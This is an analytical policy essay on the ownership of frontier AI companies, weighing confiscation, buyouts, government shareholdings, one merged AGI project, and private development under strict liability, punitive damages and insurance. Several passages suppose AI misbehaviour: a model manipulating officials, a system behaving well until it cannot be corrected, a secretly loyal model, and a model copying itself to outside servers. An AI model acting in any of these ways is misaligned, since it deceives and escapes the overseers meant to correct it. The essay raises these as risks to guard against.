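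Ackerman wants the state to confiscate the AI companies now. When readers took his column for a call to rescue them, he republished it with a preface saying that the owners "should get nothing". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a question of sovereignty. In an earlier post, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars), he argued that only the state is powerful enough to match the owners. His main reason is therefore legitimacy. He uses extinction risk as evidence against the owners, since he thinks outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

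One of Ackerman's examples is a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms legal. His better point is that a company is proposing the level of danger at which regulators may overrule it.

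Senator Sanders's bill would leave half the shares in private hands and is mostly a proposal for sharing the gains from AI. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Sanders) argues that AI developers drew on everyone's knowledge, though it also mentions the fear that AI might one day act independently with catastrophic results.

### Seven safety features for a state project

Moving the work to a government would not by itself make anyone careful. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, interviewed experts about how such a project could reduce its risks. She recommends seven features:

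1. Technical teams would report on risks at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Staff could also send emergency warnings or register dissent, with legal protection from retaliation.
2. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, and so could the president. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people.
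3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would approve or refuse the largest training runs and the main internal uses of new models.
4. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the safety work, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division would follow other countries' progress and plan for crises, including theft of a model, threats of war and an attempted coup from inside the project.
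6. A verification project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to a treaty on AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
7. A plan for automated research would limit the authority of AI systems that worked on AI, and how much they could speed up the project.

The rules on stopping work draw on Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord to halt production. In the AI project, a worried engineer would contact an official on duty, who would stop the run. This official would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and the board would settle any remaining dispute.

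The board would also control each further step, such as beginning a training run or giving a model access to more systems. The developers would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step was safe enough. The most consequential steps would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

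Some of the features copy arrangements that have worked elsewhere. She models the emergency channel on the American system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the officials using that system were reporting events they could recognise as urgent. An AI project would first need to recognise a dangerous ability, and the tests for that are still poor.

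Most of the seven do not require public ownership. Congress could order a private laboratory to admit auditors, obey an outside board and let engineers stop training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the special advantage of a single project is that it could apply one set of limits without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it. The project would have this advantage only if it had no serious rival abroad.

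### What it would cost to buy out the owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which courts normally measure by market value. For the leading AI companies, this would be a huge sum. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though HeadTopics put it at about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has no market price yet, but a June opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, predicted it would be worth over $1 trillion once listed.

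If OpenAI cost $1 trillion, the two companies together would cost between $2.3 trillion and $2.75 trillion. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so the purchase would take between a third and two-fifths of that. Buying SpaceX to obtain xAI would add about $1.95 trillion, much of it for rockets and satellites, and bring the total to around two-thirds of annual federal spending. Private investors would still own Google and Meta.

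The government could pay the owners in bonds instead of finding all the money in a single year. At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, $2.5 trillion of new debt would cost $100 billion a year in interest, about half of what the government spends on research and development. A state that believes its citizens' lives are at stake could afford that, but the plan would be very hard to get through Congress.

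After the purchase, the government would also have to meet Anthropic's computing commitments unless it renegotiated them. The $70 billion due in the first year equals about a third of the federal research budget. Anthropic's revenue, which A News put at about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, would help to pay for this as long as the company kept selling its models at the same pace. A government that bought Anthropic to slow it down might lose part of that income and still owe the suppliers.

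Some proposals try to avoid paying shareholders. Schneier and Sanders would wait until the shares were worth little, although lenders and suppliers would still have claims on a bankrupt company. Senator Bernie Sanders would collect half the shares as a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that this would still be taking property without compensation. Courts would have to settle the question if Congress passed the bill.

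Ackerman hopes to use the Defense Production Act, whose power to put government orders first falls well short of confiscation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a president might go further and use the Act to direct so many chips to a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Investors would then still own the companies but lose most of their influence. She adds that experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

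The argument against investors is about who decides whether to train more powerful models, and a law could instead take away only that decision. It might require a laboratory to get permission before training such a model, and leave the company and its existing products to the shareholders. American courts seldom order compensation when a rule restricts a dangerous activity, although owners would have a stronger case if the rule destroyed almost all of a company's value. Someone worried mainly about extinction might prefer such a law to a purchase because it would be far cheaper, but it would do much less for people who want the public to share the profits.

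### Whether the staff would stay

A government that owned a laboratory would still need the people who understand its models. Schneier and Sanders would align pay with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Most career officials in Washington earn less than about $200,000 a year, so an average Anthropic employee's shares are worth more than 200 years of such a salary. Founders and early staff probably raise that average, but HeadTopics also cites an estimate that about 2,800 employees hold at least $10 million each. Many could retire if the government paid them for their shares, and many would be angry enough to leave if it paid nothing.

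Security rules could drive out more researchers. Belfield says that protecting against foreign spies might mean checking employees' finances and private lives, requiring them to get permission to attend conferences abroad, and having them work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones. Some secure sites admit only citizens, which is a serious problem in a field that recruits worldwide. He expects such rules to damage recruitment and slow research severely.

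The government could keep more researchers by employing them through contractors, as it does at the nuclear weapons laboratories, because contractors can pay more than the civil service. Some researchers would also stay from a sense of duty, particularly those who already think the race is reckless. If others left and research slowed, a person who fears extinction might welcome the delay, as long as those who left did not join a less careful developer or take with them the people best at finding faults.

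### Developers outside American control

An American government takeover would remove investors only from American laboratories. DeepSeek and Alibaba would carry on. If foreign and open-source developers are only a few months behind, as Schneier and Sanders believe, they could build the system a state project was trying to avoid while it paused for a year. For this situation, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes telling China about the pause, sharing evidence of the danger and seeking a treaty.

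Control of chips gives governments some leverage over other countries. Belfield estimates that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, so governments could refuse to supply countries that did not regulate frontier training. But several of those companies are outside the United States, including ASML, the Dutch maker of essential machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips. Their governments could slow a purely American project by withholding supplies, though Belfield doubts that allies who depend on American protection would do this.

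Checking that others had stopped would also be difficult. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, but Hastings-Woodhouse explains that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace showing whether the chips had been doing permitted or forbidden work. She and Belfield want future chips to have built-in controls, but these could take years to develop and would not affect chips that companies and governments already own.

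## The objection that state control replaces one set of incentives with another

If investors lose the power to decide when to train a more dangerous model, officials and the managers they appoint will gain it. These people can have strong reasons to hurry even if they own no shares.

### What officials would gain

A minister in charge of a state AI project would probably win the most praise for keeping ahead of China. In September 2026 President Trump cited competition with China when he rejected calls from AI executives to slow down, and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That competition would continue even if the government bought out every shareholder.

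Bigger budgets are another reward. They bring the head of a public programme more staff, higher rank and more influence, even though he or she cannot keep a profit. If the programme paused for a year, its head would have to explain to Congress why it still needed the money, and other departments would want it.

A state project would also have good reasons for secrecy, since spies would try to steal its models. But an official who can classify a worrying test result can hide it from voters too, and an engineer who reveals it might go to prison.

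Elections create a different incentive for speed. A president who delays a useful model immediately faces slower growth and complaints from industry, but gets no credit if the delay prevents a disaster. Americans also make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so most of the people an extinction would kill cannot vote in US elections.

Ordinary state-owned companies already have some of these problems. Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute quotes reports in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that politicians interfere in such companies for political reasons and sometimes use them to reward supporters or finance parties.

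Not every public incentive favours haste, though. Officials who approve medicines get more blame for a drug that kills people than for a good drug that arrives late, so they tend to be cautious. A civil servant on a fixed salary would also gain far less from an early launch than an Anthropic employee with millions of dollars in shares. The objection shows that removing profit is not enough to make a project careful, but it doesn't establish whether the new incentives would be better or worse.

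### A model of who keeps the savings

Economists have a standard way to compare state and private control. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) worked out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so, using prisons as their main example.

Ownership matters mainly because contracts have gaps. If the government could write a contract that covered everything, it could demand the same things of a contractor as of its own employee. A prison contract can specify the number of meals, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. Whoever controls the prison decides the matters that the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control.

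Suppose the manager can spend effort in two ways. Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it also lowers quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improving the service, which adds β(i) after the extra running costs. The contract covers neither kind of change. Measuring effort in dollars, society's total gain is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private contractor does not need permission to cut costs, so he keeps the whole saving while the government suffers the drop in quality. Improvements are different, because he earns nothing from them unless the government agrees to pay more. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides bargain and split the gain equally. The contractor therefore tries to maximise

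c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so she has to bargain over the damage as well as the saving. The government can also replace her and carry on with some of her ideas. If λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on her staying, she tries to maximise

(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The manager's share of each effect therefore depends on who owns the prison:

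| Manager | Saving | Damage | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | All | All | All |
| Private contractor | All | None | Half |
| Public manager | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

The contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality, while the public manager puts too little into both. Costs are always lower under the contractor, but quality could be higher or lower, depending on whether his improvements outweigh the harm from his cost-cutting.

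### A $10 million saving with $30 million of damage

Suppose a company develops AI models for the government under contract, and its manager finds that skipping some safety tests would save $10 million but do $30 million of hidden damage. The contractor would gain $10 million, so he would skip the tests, even though society would suffer a net loss of $20 million. A public manager would need approval from an official, who would refuse if he understood the damage.

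This case falls slightly outside the model, since Hart and colleagues assume that a cut never does more damage than it saves, though they say that the opposite case is easy to analyse. The damage is also "hidden" only in the sense that the government can see it but cannot prove it in court. The government would then pay the contractor to keep the tests. If they split the $20 million gain equally, he would receive $20 million, made up of the $10 million saving he gave up and $10 million as his half of the gain. The tests would go ahead, but he would have learned that he can make good money by finding harmful cuts.

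If the government cannot see the damage, it has no reason to offer him anything, and he skips the tests. But an official supervising a public manager would not see the damage either, and would approve the cut because it saves $10 million. Public ownership would still help a little, because the manager would receive at most half the saving and so have less reason to suggest the cut. Unseen damage is the more worrying case for extinction risk, since a system that behaved well until nobody could correct it would fool officials as easily as shareholders.

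In the model, the contractor can also be the better choice. Suppose a better way of monitoring AI models would be worth $40 million and would take $15 million of effort to develop. The contractor would get half the value, $20 million, so he would develop it. A public manager with λ at one half would get only $10 million, so she would not develop it, and society would lose a net gain of $25 million. She would get as much as the contractor only if the government could not use her ideas without her.

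Public provision is better when cutting costs does great hidden damage and either there is little left to improve or public managers are hard to replace. Private provision is better when innovation matters and the damage is small, or when a contract can forbid the damage. Hart and colleagues count weapons as a case for private provision, because an army can test whether a missile meets its specification and better designs are very valuable.

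"The Proper Scope of Government" leans towards public ownership for prisons, though on thin evidence. Private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the company had hired some guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, and when a riot broke out in 1995 the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The company had broken its contract on training, and the immigration service had not done what it could to enforce it. The episode counts against the contractor, but the weak enforcement also gives some reason to doubt that the service would have run the centre well itself.

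Frontier AI has features of both prisons and weapons, because skipping tests could do enormous damage and new methods of control are badly needed. Hart and colleagues found a similar mixture in schools, where their basic model gave no clear answer. They favoured private schools with public vouchers because parents can judge schools and choose between them. Customers can't judge extinction risk the way parents judge schools, so competition does not settle whether AI development should be private or state-run. Leading researchers are scarce, which favours the state somewhat, because a public project that could not replace them would have to let them keep more of the value of their ideas.

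Hart and colleagues then drop the assumption that the official wants only what is good for society. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a much larger bribe for a secure contract than anyone would pay for a public job they could lose the next day. A politician who wants to give jobs to supporters keeps too much in public hands.

The model leaves out elections and military rivalry, but both are easy to add to the invented case. Suppose the official expects only a fifth of the $30 million damage to come to light before the next election, and ignores the rest. He weighs $6 million of damage against a $10 million saving and approves the cut, so the tests are not run even though nobody makes a profit.

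### The state as owner and regulator

A private laboratory and its regulator are at least separate institutions. If the government owned the laboratory, a regulator who stopped a training run would be delaying a project that their own president had promised to the country. Kalash adds that the government would also be a customer and the competition authority, so it might protect its laboratory from rivals and lawsuits. A state laboratory could hardly refuse the government that owned it, whereas a private company can refuse a customer, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

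Supporters of state control can reply that governments often separate the jobs of promoting and regulating a technology. In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new body. Congress could do the same for AI by creating a licensing board with its own budget and members whom the head of the project could not dismiss. Private ownership does not guarantee an independent regulator either. The airline regulators whom Alfred Kahn criticised had grown close to private companies.

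This reply has merit, but a president who wanted the project to go faster could appoint sympathetic people to the board. A private company would at least have its own lawyers and reasons to tell the press if officials pressed it to cut corners.

### One project instead of several

Ownership and competition are separate questions, as Hart and colleagues point out, and a government could own several laboratories and let them compete. But many plans for state control would merge the laboratories. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging them would probably do more harm than good.

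A merger would reduce racing between Western laboratories, though teams inside one project might still compete. Regulation could slow the companies without a merger. A merger would also end the rivalry that leads companies to test each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips might give America a bigger lead, which it could use to pause just before AI became most dangerous. But a huge project could be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

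It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be better protected against theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the best protection the government has. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it were very large, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could probably secure several companies well enough by helping them or imposing strict rules.

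Their main worry is concentration of power. With no rival project, few outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had trained the country's most capable system to be secretly loyal to that person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI to resist with. And one president could probably work more closely with a single project than with five companies. In the worst case, a small group could seize power and keep it permanently.

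Many supporters of a merger would reply that Forethought gives too little weight to extinction. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher may prefer one project because fewer teams could then build something uncontrollable. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a higher estimate could change the answer. The answer could also change if regulation of private racing proved unworkable, or if China lacked the chips to respond.

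They also describe designs that would limit the power of a single project. The project might only carry out the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Requiring permits to train much more capable models could bring some of the same benefits without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. That seems right, but a government that would run a single project badly would probably also be bad at regulating several.

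### A state project that provokes its rivals

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons people gave for a race to superintelligence were also reasons to avoid one. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

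People who want to race usually assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain such a decisive military advantage that even the threat of nuclear retaliation would no longer deter it. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and reason that China or Russia would then see the American project as a threat to its survival. If the rival could steal the research, it could keep up and America would gain little. Otherwise, it would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or ordinary missiles in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

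A rival might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. It might also hold off if it didn't know about the project, but an effort of this size would be very hard to hide. Concentrating the work in a few secure sites would also make the project easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers for a country that finishes first. One country can only gain such an advantage if AI improves extremely fast, which would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control it. And whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to defeat any domestic opposition, so winning the race might end American democracy.

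They give an example of how a government could run these risks even with no investors involved. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control and ending humanity. They also think that, if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead.

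But the 20 per cent depends partly on whether China expects America to race. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. These invented scores for one country illustrate the idea (higher is better):

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 1 |

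Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 6p + (1 − p), or 5p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 20 per cent, so inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both countries from racing. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 6, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust would not help. Economists call this last case a prisoner's dilemma.

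So the argument depends on how much leaders expect to gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think the gain is small, because the winner could be attacked, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A president who believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall may disagree. More recently, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

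Defenders of state control reply that China would have nearly as much to fear from a superintelligence built by OpenAI, since the US government could commandeer it. Private ownership makes this threat less obvious but doesn't remove it. They also argue that a government can sign a treaty on behalf of a laboratory it owns and order the laboratory to stop. A national project might calm rivals if it existed to slow the work down and let them check that it was doing so.

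Both replies are reasonable, but the second depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI by its enormous data centres. That would be difficult if companies served customers from similar data centres, and Katzke and Futerman concede that it would be harder still if developers could spread training across many sites. A project shared between governments might reassure rivals more than a national one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that option, though most of it is unfinished and the group does not plan to continue it.

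### Government shareholdings

When a state buys some of a company's shares, the arrangement looks like a compromise between private and state ownership. Its effect on safety depends on how much power the state has over the company and how much the state stands to gain from the company's growth.

Senator Sanders's bill would give the state a great deal of both. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down", Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reported.

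The dividend would work against this. Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion and to pay out 5 per cent of that a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a pause in development cut the value of the shares by a fifth, a family of four would lose about $800 a year. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, and in that sense Sanders is right that they could not lose money in a crash. But a commissioner who voted for a pause would still be voting to cut everybody's payment, perhaps just before an election.

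OpenAI's reported offer is far smaller. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered it in July. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, a figure quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That is about two days of federal spending. The government already has an interest in the company's success because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, and a further 5 per cent would hardly change its incentives.

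It could still change how politicians treat OpenAI. Techdirt quotes news reports that described the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington. Its writer, Mike Masnick, thinks companies would really be paying the president not to attack them. If he is right, OpenAI could buy gentler treatment from officials who might otherwise restrict it.

In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, and took no seat on its board. Its golden share in U.S. Steel gives it far more power, enough to keep the unprofitable Illinois plant open. With a similar veto at an AI laboratory, the government could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also prevent the laboratory from cancelling one that the president wanted.

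Kalash proposes that a separate fund hold non-voting shares in the company, so that the ministries that regulate or buy AI would not also own it. Any directors the fund appointed would be independent and have a purely financial task. The company would get no exemption from liability or competition law and no promise of a rescue.

These rules would make it harder for politicians to tell a model what to say or to protect a favoured company. They would do less to reduce the incentive to pursue growth, because a shareholder without votes gains as much as any other when the shares rise. Directors with a purely financial task might even press for speed. Kalash's fund, unlike Sanders's commissioners, could not vote to slow a company down, so taking away votes to prevent political meddling also takes away the power that someone worried about extinction would want the state to have. That matters less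 if an independent regulator can stop dangerous work. Spreading the fund's money widely would also help. Norway's public fund, which Sanders admires, owns no more than 10 per cent of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

Nobody had applied these remedies to an AI laboratory by early December 2026, because no laboratory had publicly agreed to give the government shares. TAG24 gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. It also reported that Trump's Treasury secretary preferred to put any shares into investment accounts for children, while his commerce secretary preferred a national fund. Anthropic had not discussed a shareholding with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Around the start of October, Trump told TIME only that he "might" take shares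 in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The government and the companies have made more progress on a voluntary safety accord, which six technology companies signed at the end of September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date. The announcement did not include any government shareholding.

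## The case for private development under liability, insurance and outside audit

The voluntary accord keeps the laboratories private and adds an outside auditor. Some lawyers and economists would also keep them private, but make the owners pay for the harm their systems cause. Investors who expected to pay would have a reason to want more testing, and the government would not have to run a laboratory or know how to make a model safe.

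Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has worked out a detailed version of this idea. He would make developers pay for accidents even if they had been careful, require them to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and add damages for risks too large to insure, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave in February.

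### Negligence and strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, someone who causes an accident pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an AI agent working for a bank breaks into a hospital's computers, harming patients. To win damages from the developer, the patients would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the break-in. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil expects this to be extremely difficult. The patients could not argue that the developer should never have built the system, because American courts do not count that as a reasonable precaution.

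Under strict liability, the patients would only have to show that the system caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Courts regard those activities as "abnormally dangerous", so the people who engage in them must pay anyone they injure, however careful they were. Weil wants courts or legislatures to classify training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it, strict liability could apply to each company whose own part was abnormally dangerous.

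The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether a laboratory builds a risky system at all. A developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing under negligence for the harm its system still causes, but under strict liability it pays for that harm too, so it has a reason to wait if it cannot make the system safe enough. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Weil said that a company that saw a one in a million chance of extinction should want to wait six months for better tools. He prefers liability to detailed rules because the laboratories have most of the expertise, and even they do not yet know which precautions would be enough.

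### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule works well if the company cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. He will treat the accident as though it would cost $30,000, since he has nothing more to lose. Economists call such a person judgment-proof, and a large company can be too if the possible harm is large enough.

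Some invented figures show how far this could go with AI. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. That is about the cost of a million deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value of a statistical life that American regulators use. (If people will pay $1,000 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.)

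- The expected harm is 0.1 per cent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion.
- The laboratory's expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $100 billion, or $100 million.

The owners therefore bear only 1 per cent of the danger they create. A precaution costing $1 billion that eliminated the danger would leave society $9 billion better off but the owners $900 million worse off.

Negligence sometimes does better than strict liability here. Suppose the laboratory could halve the danger for $80 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $50 million, so the laboratory would not take it. Under negligence, if a court counted the precaution as reasonable care, a laboratory that took it would owe nothing after an accident, so it would spend $80 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Shavell proves that negligence has this advantage when the injurer's assets fall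 within a certain range below the possible harm. But the advantage depends on courts knowing what care to demand, and this laboratory would not spend more than $100 million under either rule.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether AI laboratories could pay a claim of $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure. Google and Microsoft clearly could, while Anthropic and OpenAI might have gone bankrupt unless investors gave them more money. The laboratories have become much richer since then. After its share sale, Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could now pay for a very serious accident, but still not for one that killed a million people.

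A laboratory's market value also overstates what victims could collect. Trout points out that much of a young AI company's worth lies in its methods and its staff, who can leave. If the company collapsed, its owners would still lose the full $100 billion, so the deterrent would be the same, but a court might find far less to share among the victims.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

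Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. American courts normally use them to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would also use them when a smaller AI accident revealed that the developer had risked something much worse. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains that he wants developers to expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause.

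In the invented example, the owners expect to lose $100 million from a danger that costs society $10 billion, which leaves a gap of $9.9 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident, after which the courts still work. The punitive award that closes the gap is

$9.9 billion ÷ 0.10 = $99 billion

A single award would therefore take nearly all of the company's value. If the smaller accident had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, the award would have to be $198 billion, which is more than the laboratory could pay. For this company, the remedy works fully only if the warning accident is at least about a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe.

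Counting the risk of extinction makes the sums larger still. On AXRP, Weil imagined a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per death, they come to $1 billion and $80 billion, so the chance of extinction, though tiny, would account for almost all of the award. With a 10 per cent chance of a warning accident, the award would be about $810 billion, or roughly half of what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. Anyone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or more would arrive at sums no company could pay, so for them the scheme would amount to a ban, if it worked at all.

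#### Whether a jury could set the figure

Experts for each side would testify about the risk, and the jury would decide what the developer should have believed when it trained or released the system. The accident itself would be part of the evidence. Weil thinks the scheme can work even if individual juries make large mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't consistently favor one side, because a company decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will face.

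The damages would depend largely on how closely the accident resembled the catastrophe. A chatbot that gave someone the wrong dose of a medicine might cost its developer only ordinary damages, while a model that copied itself to outside servers and committed crimes could bring an enormous punitive award. Weil wants the award to be large only if the precautions that would have prevented the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. He takes seriously the possibility that companies would otherwise learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without reducing the main danger.

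Courts could not easily adopt the scheme by themselves. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute would also warn developers in advance, whereas a court can rule only after somebody has sued.

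In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout doubts that the threat would change much inside a laboratory, because damages awarded for a related danger that never materialised are a vague and unreliable signal of what a company should do differently. Weil concedes in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research group, that estimating such dangers is very hard, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of them. That is true, but a jury has to put a dollar figure on the danger, whereas a regulator can act on a rough judgement that it is too high.

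#### Catastrophes without warning

Courts could not award damages after human extinction, so a developer could only be made to pay for earlier accidents. Some may already have happened, since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. But a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause no earlier accident for its developer to pay for.

Weil admits that his scheme would not work well in such a world. Developers' expectations matter more than the facts, because managers who think warning accidents are rare, or who are confident that their own model is safe, will not fear a punitive award even if they are wrong. Partly for this reason, Weil wants the law to require insurance before a company trains or deploys an advanced system, so that managers would have to persuade an insurer more cautious than they are.

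### What an insurer adds

An insurer charges for a danger before anything has gone wrong, so a company that can lower its premium by taking a precaution saves money every year, even without an accident. Insurers also inspect their customers, refuse those they consider reckless, and attach conditions to their policies. Many will not cover a business against hacking, for example, unless its staff need more than a password to log in.

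Insurers sometimes also pay for research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crashes cars and publishes safety ratings. Such research is a public good, and a few large insurers found it easier to share the cost than millions of drivers would have. Trout hopes that an AI insurer would similarly fund research into controlling advanced systems. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, although he says his employer did not pay for the study.

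Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe its customer's precautions ties the premium to them, and compulsory insurance then leads the customer to take the right amount of care. If the insurer cannot observe them, a fully insured customer takes no care. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility might train its operators well because its own $200 million would be at risk. With the policy, it might not bother if the insurer could not judge the training. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that compulsory insurance tends to weaken precautions that insurers cannot see.

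Insurers would find it much harder to assess the risk from an AI laboratory than from a car. Trout accepts this, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. An insurer could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, which would encourage those companies to scale back but not to take more care.

#### How well insurers judge catastrophes

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 analysis of premiums found that insurers assumed one serious core accident in about 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years, or one-fiftieth of the risk. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared both estimates with actual events, and the insurers' estimate was closer.

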